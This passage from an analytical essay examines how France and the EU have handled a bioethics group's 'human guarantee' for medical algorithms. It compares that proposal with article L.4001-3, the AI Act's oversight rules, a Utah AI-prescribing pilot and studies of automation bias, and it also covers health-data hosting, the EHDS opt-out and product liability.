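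The Hub presented the move as the result of planning that began in 2019, when it published a study on how to change hosts. But the change took more than six years to start, so the choice of host was not easily reversible in practice. Both of the group's goals, protecting health data and sharing them, suffered. Critics of Microsoft still worried about confidentiality, and researchers lacked the simpler access that a permanent copy would have given them.

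Choosing a French company also left some security questions open. In April, Scaleway was still seeking SecNumCloud, the state's demanding security qualification, according to Compare the Cloud's *Scaleway picked as sovereign cloud host for France's Health Data Hub*. *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* (Boero, 2026) reports that in August the prime minister made version 3.2 of that standard compulsory for the state's most sensitive data in private clouds.

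Hospitals have a similar problem. The authorities have spent €75 million on hospital data warehouses. *75 millions d'euros pour les données de santé des hôpitaux* (Boero, 2026) reports that in November the Cour des comptes recognised progress on the warehouses but regretted that control over hosting remained incomplete.

### The European opt-out

The European Health Data Space regulation of 2025 will give the whole EU common rules for the secondary use of health data, most of which will apply from March 2029. Data holders will have to make health data available for permitted purposes, through public bodies that issue permits. Patients' consent will not be required, but they will be able to opt out at any time without giving a reason, and to reverse that choice. Member states may allow exceptions to the opt-out for certain important public-interest uses.

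The regulation includes several protections that the group or its witnesses wanted. Users must work in secure computing environments and may not try to re-identify anyone. They may not use the data to exclude people from insurance or credit, or to raise their premiums. However, European lawmakers rejected the group's condition that people must have legitimate reasons to withdraw.

An opt-out does not affect permits that the authorities have already granted, so a study under way can keep its data. But a team that applies for a permit later will usually not receive the records of patients who have opted out, including any who did so because a treatment harmed them.

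## How did the report want digital health regulated, and what became of the human guarantee?

The working group wanted digital health regulated mostly through standards, certification and professional guidance, with the human guarantee as the main exception. In 2021 Parliament passed an article on medical algorithms, but it contains almost nothing of what the group meant by a human guarantee. European law goes further on human oversight, but those rules will apply to medical devices only from August 2028.

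### Two reasons for restraint

The CCNE group's first reason followed from its argument about under-use. It feared that broad binding rules would add to the obstacles already keeping innovations from patients. It also thought that a national law could do little to control a global market, and that if rules slowed French developers, patients and doctors would soon ask for tools built in countries with weaker safeguards. To show how much countries already differed, the group cited the American regulator's approval in April 2018 of IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina.

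The first reason depends on that argument, and rules about software were not what held back kidney care. The argument about imports is weaker than it looks. To sell diagnostic software in France, a foreign company needs the same European safety mark, the CE mark, as a French one. A French rule on how doctors use algorithms would also cover foreign programs. The worry about imports applies more to tools that patients use on their own, such as a chatbot on a phone.

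The group made a better argument only later, when it discussed soft law. In December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software that checks a patient's data for dangerous drug combinations or excessive doses is a medical device. It also held that the CE mark is enough to put such software on the market, so France could not require its own prior authorisation as well. After the ruling, Parliament had little room to regulate the products, but it could still regulate how doctors and hospitals use them. The human guarantee is mostly a rule about that use.

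### Soft law, eight years later

The group asked for a "strong and rapid" initiative in the following months to create soft law for digital health. It suggested that the health authority, HAS, lead the work on professional standards, supported by a provision in the law. Existing standards were fragmentary, and the group's one concrete example was a prototype at the Imagine institute for the good use of AI on genetic data.

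The report also proposed that companies treat the responsible use of digital technology as part of their social responsibility. It cited a France Stratégie study of more than 8,500 French firms, which associated responsible practices with average economic gains of 13%. But the study covered responsible practices in general, and profitable firms may have more money to spend on them. It is also weak evidence that voluntary rules protect patients.

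The standards took years. HAS's *Accompagner le bon usage des systèmes d'IA en contexte de soins* (2025) describes two new criteria on digital technology in hospital certification, which apply to visits from September 2025. The criteria are soft law, but they have some force because certification is mandatory for French hospitals. HAS then worked with the data protection authority, the CNIL, on a guide to AI in care. The draft that the CNIL (2026) opened to public comment had separate sheets on human control, traceability, performance monitoring and the removal of old systems.

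The two authorities adopted the final guide on 18 November 2026, nearly eight years after the report. Frapin (2026), in *IA en santé*, reports that the guide creates no new obligations but clarifies rules scattered across several texts. According to Loupia (2026), in *La HAS et la CNIL listent les obligations des cabinets médicaux*, a self-employed doctor must check the tool's CE mark, train in its use and validate every decision made with its help.

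The guide is useful in the way the group wanted. But it mainly explains binding law, so it is not much evidence that soft law alone could have been enough.

### Liability

Under EU law, the maker of a defective product can escape liability if scientific knowledge at the time of sale did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The group thought this "development-risk" defence might cover harm from behaviour that an algorithm had learned after its initial programming. It wrote that such harm was not at all theoretical and would probably grow, yet it concluded that existing law handled damage fairly well and that reform was not an immediate priority. The worry seems somewhat overstated, since a maker who sells a program that keeps changing can hardly argue that nobody could have foreseen a change for the worse. But if the group believed the risk was real, it had little reason to wait for the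 EU to act, because EU law already allowed each country to remove the defence, and France had done so for products derived from the human body. The EU has since addressed much of the problem in Directive 2024/2853, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product, requires courts to consider its ability to keep learning, and lets them presume a defect in some cases where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The development-risk defence remains, but it now depends on what could be discovered for as long as the maker controls the product, which can include years of updates. The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on liability for AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

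### What the human guarantee consists of

The group wrote that three things could provide the guarantee:

- regular checks, both targeted and random, of the treatment options that the software proposes;
- a second human medical opinion, at the request of a patient or a health professional;
- the professional's final control over decisions, in interaction with the patient, so that they suit each specific situation.

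The group took its idea for a second opinion from the French telemedicine society. If a patient or the treating doctor doubted an algorithm's diagnosis, another doctor would review the case remotely.

Most of this comes from the five "keys" that David Gruson's initiative, Ethik IA, published in March 2018. The second key contains the checks and the second opinion in almost the same words, but the group added the professional's final control. The group also softened Ethik IA's statement that the checks and the second opinion *must* provide the guarantee, saying only that they *could*. It extended the principle from AI to digital technology in general, which is hard to make sense of for something like a shared patient record.

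The other keys concern information and consent, regulation graded by the sensitivity of the data, help for health professions as their work changes, and independent external supervision. For the last, an outside authority would check compliance with the principles and commission regular studies of AI's effects. The group left external supervision out of its shared conclusions.

I think this was the most serious gap in the proposal.

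Without an outside supervisor, only the hospitals that buy and use the software check it, and they could stop checking without anyone else knowing.

### The constitutional decision

The group found legal support in the Constitutional Council's decision 2018-765 DC of 12 June 2018, on a new data protection law. According to the group, the Council held that an algorithm cannot be the "exclusive" basis of an individual decision. This is not quite right. The Council upheld a law that lets the administration base some individual decisions on an algorithm alone, but only under certain conditions:

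- The administration must tell the person that it used an algorithm and be able to explain how it worked.
- It cannot decide an appeal by algorithm alone.
- It cannot rely on an algorithm alone if the processing involves sensitive data, which include health data.
- It cannot rely solely on a program that revises its own rules without human control and validation.

The group correctly reported the condition on self-revising programs and sensibly read it as a call for human supervision, not a ban on all autonomous software. But the decision concerns administrative acts, which do not include a doctor's choice of treatment. It is a good analogy for the human guarantee, but it did not oblige Parliament to enact that guarantee.

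### How many cases would someone have to check?

The group did not say how many of an algorithm's proposals a hospital should review. If 2% of the proposals are wrong and the reviewer recognises every error, the chance of finding at least one error in 50 randomly chosen proposals is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. With 150 proposals, it is about 95%.

| Situation | 50 cases reviewed | 150 cases reviewed |
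|---|---|---|
| 2% of proposals wrong, reviewer notices every error | 64% | 95% |
| 2% wrong, reviewer notices half the errors | 39% | 78% |
| 0.2% wrong, reviewer notices every error | 10% | 26% |

A small random check can therefore reveal that a fairly poor tool makes mistakes, although one error is little evidence of the true error rate. Better tools require larger checks. At an error rate of 0.2%, a hospital would need to review about 1,500 cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

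Targeted checks help when errors cluster. If all the errors in the 2% example occur in a tenth of the patients, say those with a rare heart condition, then the error rate among those patients is 20%. Checking ten of their cases gives an 89% chance of finding at least one error. But it is hard to know which patients to check, so it makes sense to combine targeted and random checks, as the group proposed.

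A pilot in Utah has a more specific rule. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) reports that an AI from Nolla Health may prescribe acne treatments from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves each of the first 100 prescriptions, reviews the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. If the AI had a 2% error rate, there would be an 87% chance of at least one error in the first 100 prescriptions, and the physician could stop it before it reached the patient.

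Utah's rule is clearer than the French group's about when and how much to check, but it ends the professional's final control after 100 prescriptions. The group wanted to keep that control permanently. Ending it may be acceptable for creams, but would be much harder to defend for cancer treatment.

### What Parliament passed

In 2019, a committee of deputies examining the bioethics bill heard Gruson and Kirchner. Its chair, Agnès Firmin Le Bodo, said this would be the first bioethics law to address AI, according to the Assemblée nationale's record.

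Article 17 of the *Loi no 2021-1017 du 2 août 2021 relative à la bioéthique* added article L. 4001-3 to the public health code. It covers medical devices whose algorithms have learned from massive data sets. A professional who decides to use one must make sure the patient is told about it and, where appropriate, about the resulting interpretation. The professionals concerned must also know that the device is in use and have access to the patient's data and the results. Designers must make sure users can understand how the algorithm works. A ministerial order is to specify the types of device and how professionals may use them.

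| Part of the human guarantee | In article L. 4001-3? |
|---|---|
| Regular targeted and random checks | No |
| Second human opinion on request | No |
| Professional's final control | Not stated, though the article assumes that a professional decides to use the device |

Article 17 falls short of the human guarantee, although supporters often present it as the guarantee's entry into French law. The article gives doctors information they need for oversight and adds explainability to what the group proposed. But a hospital could comply fully without ever reviewing a sample of cases or offering anyone a second opinion. The government's original bill went slightly further by requiring a professional's involvement when anyone adapted an algorithm's settings for a particular patient, but Parliament dropped this requirement.

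The missing final control probably matters least, since French law already reserves medical practice for qualified professionals and holds them responsible for their decisions. The loss of the second opinion matters more, because the GDPR gives people a right to human intervention only when a decision that significantly affects them is entirely automated. That right does not help a patient whose doctor simply accepts what the software proposes.

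### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems. These systems include AI in medical devices that an independent body must assess before sale, but not every program a doctor might use. Article 14 requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret their results, override them and stop the system. It mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority, and makers must monitor how their systems perform after sale.

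This covers final control much better than the French article does, and the makers' monitoring partly meets the need for regular checks. It still gives patients no right to a second opinion.

Under the Act, these requirements were originally due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In May 2026 the EU institutions agreed on an amendment that moves the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed placing medical devices in a part of the Act where most of the high-risk requirements would not apply to them directly. If lawmakers accept this, the human guarantee will depend largely on rules for medical devices and on national law.

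### The 2026 consultation and Opinion 153

CCNE's *États généraux de la bioéthique 2026* (2026) summarises a French public consultation that returned to the subject, but it is not an official position of the committee. The consultation's 30 regional meetings on digital technology, AI and health drew 2,151 participants. They were not a representative sample, but they agreed almost unanimously that humans must keep strict control of medical decisions. Some associations asked for regular evaluations to stop professionals from becoming passive. Several reported that patients were already receiving test or scan results that no professional had reviewed.

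One institution wanted patients to have a right to a decision made without AI where their situation justified it. This would demand more of hospitals than the group's second opinion, because they would have to keep enough doctors who could do the work without the software. According to the synthesis, human control may not be realistic when the technology changes so quickly, and training and critical judgement may matter more.

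In December 2026 the committee published its own conclusions as Opinion 153, on bioethical questions for future generations. The CCNE calls the opinion a "compass" for the next bioethics law. Its announcement lists digital tools and AI among the factors that affect people's health, along with climate, food and financial constraints, and calls for an assessment of their risks. The announcement does not mention the human guarantee.

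### Do human reviewers catch the errors?

The main objection to the human guarantee is that a person who approves a machine's proposals may not really be checking them. Gènéthique's *IA en santé* (2026) reported that in November 2026 a union of self-employed doctors attacked a British company's vision of AI-based care, saying that "the patient becomes a line of code, and the doctor a signature".

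A small trial on written cases suggests that training alone will not make final control reliable. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan, all trained in AI, to two groups. Both could consult a chatbot's advice on six cases, but for one group the advice contained deliberate errors in three of them. Those doctors were free to ignore the errors but often did not. Their average score for diagnostic reasoning was 73.3%, compared with 84.9% in the group given correct advice.

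Doctors may also lose the skill they need to disagree with an AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. A drop of about a fifth in a few months is worrying, although the study was observational and other changes at the centres may explain part of it.

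Defenders of the human guarantee can reply that people and software sometimes do better together, as in the Swedish mammography trial, where a radiologist still read every image. They can add that the guarantee never rested on the treating doctor alone. Ethik IA has since promoted "human guarantee colleges", in which professionals and patient representatives regularly review samples of cases after the fact. On this view, oversight should continue, and doctors should keep practising without AI to limit the loss of skill.

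This is a good reply for the checks and second opinions, provided that the reviewers reach their own view before they see the algorithm's. A second doctor who starts from the software's diagnosis is open to the same bias as the first. The group did not ask for such blind review, which would take a lot of doctors' time. A doctor would have to assess 150 cases afresh for the 150-case check, and about 1,500 for a tool with a 0.2% error rate.
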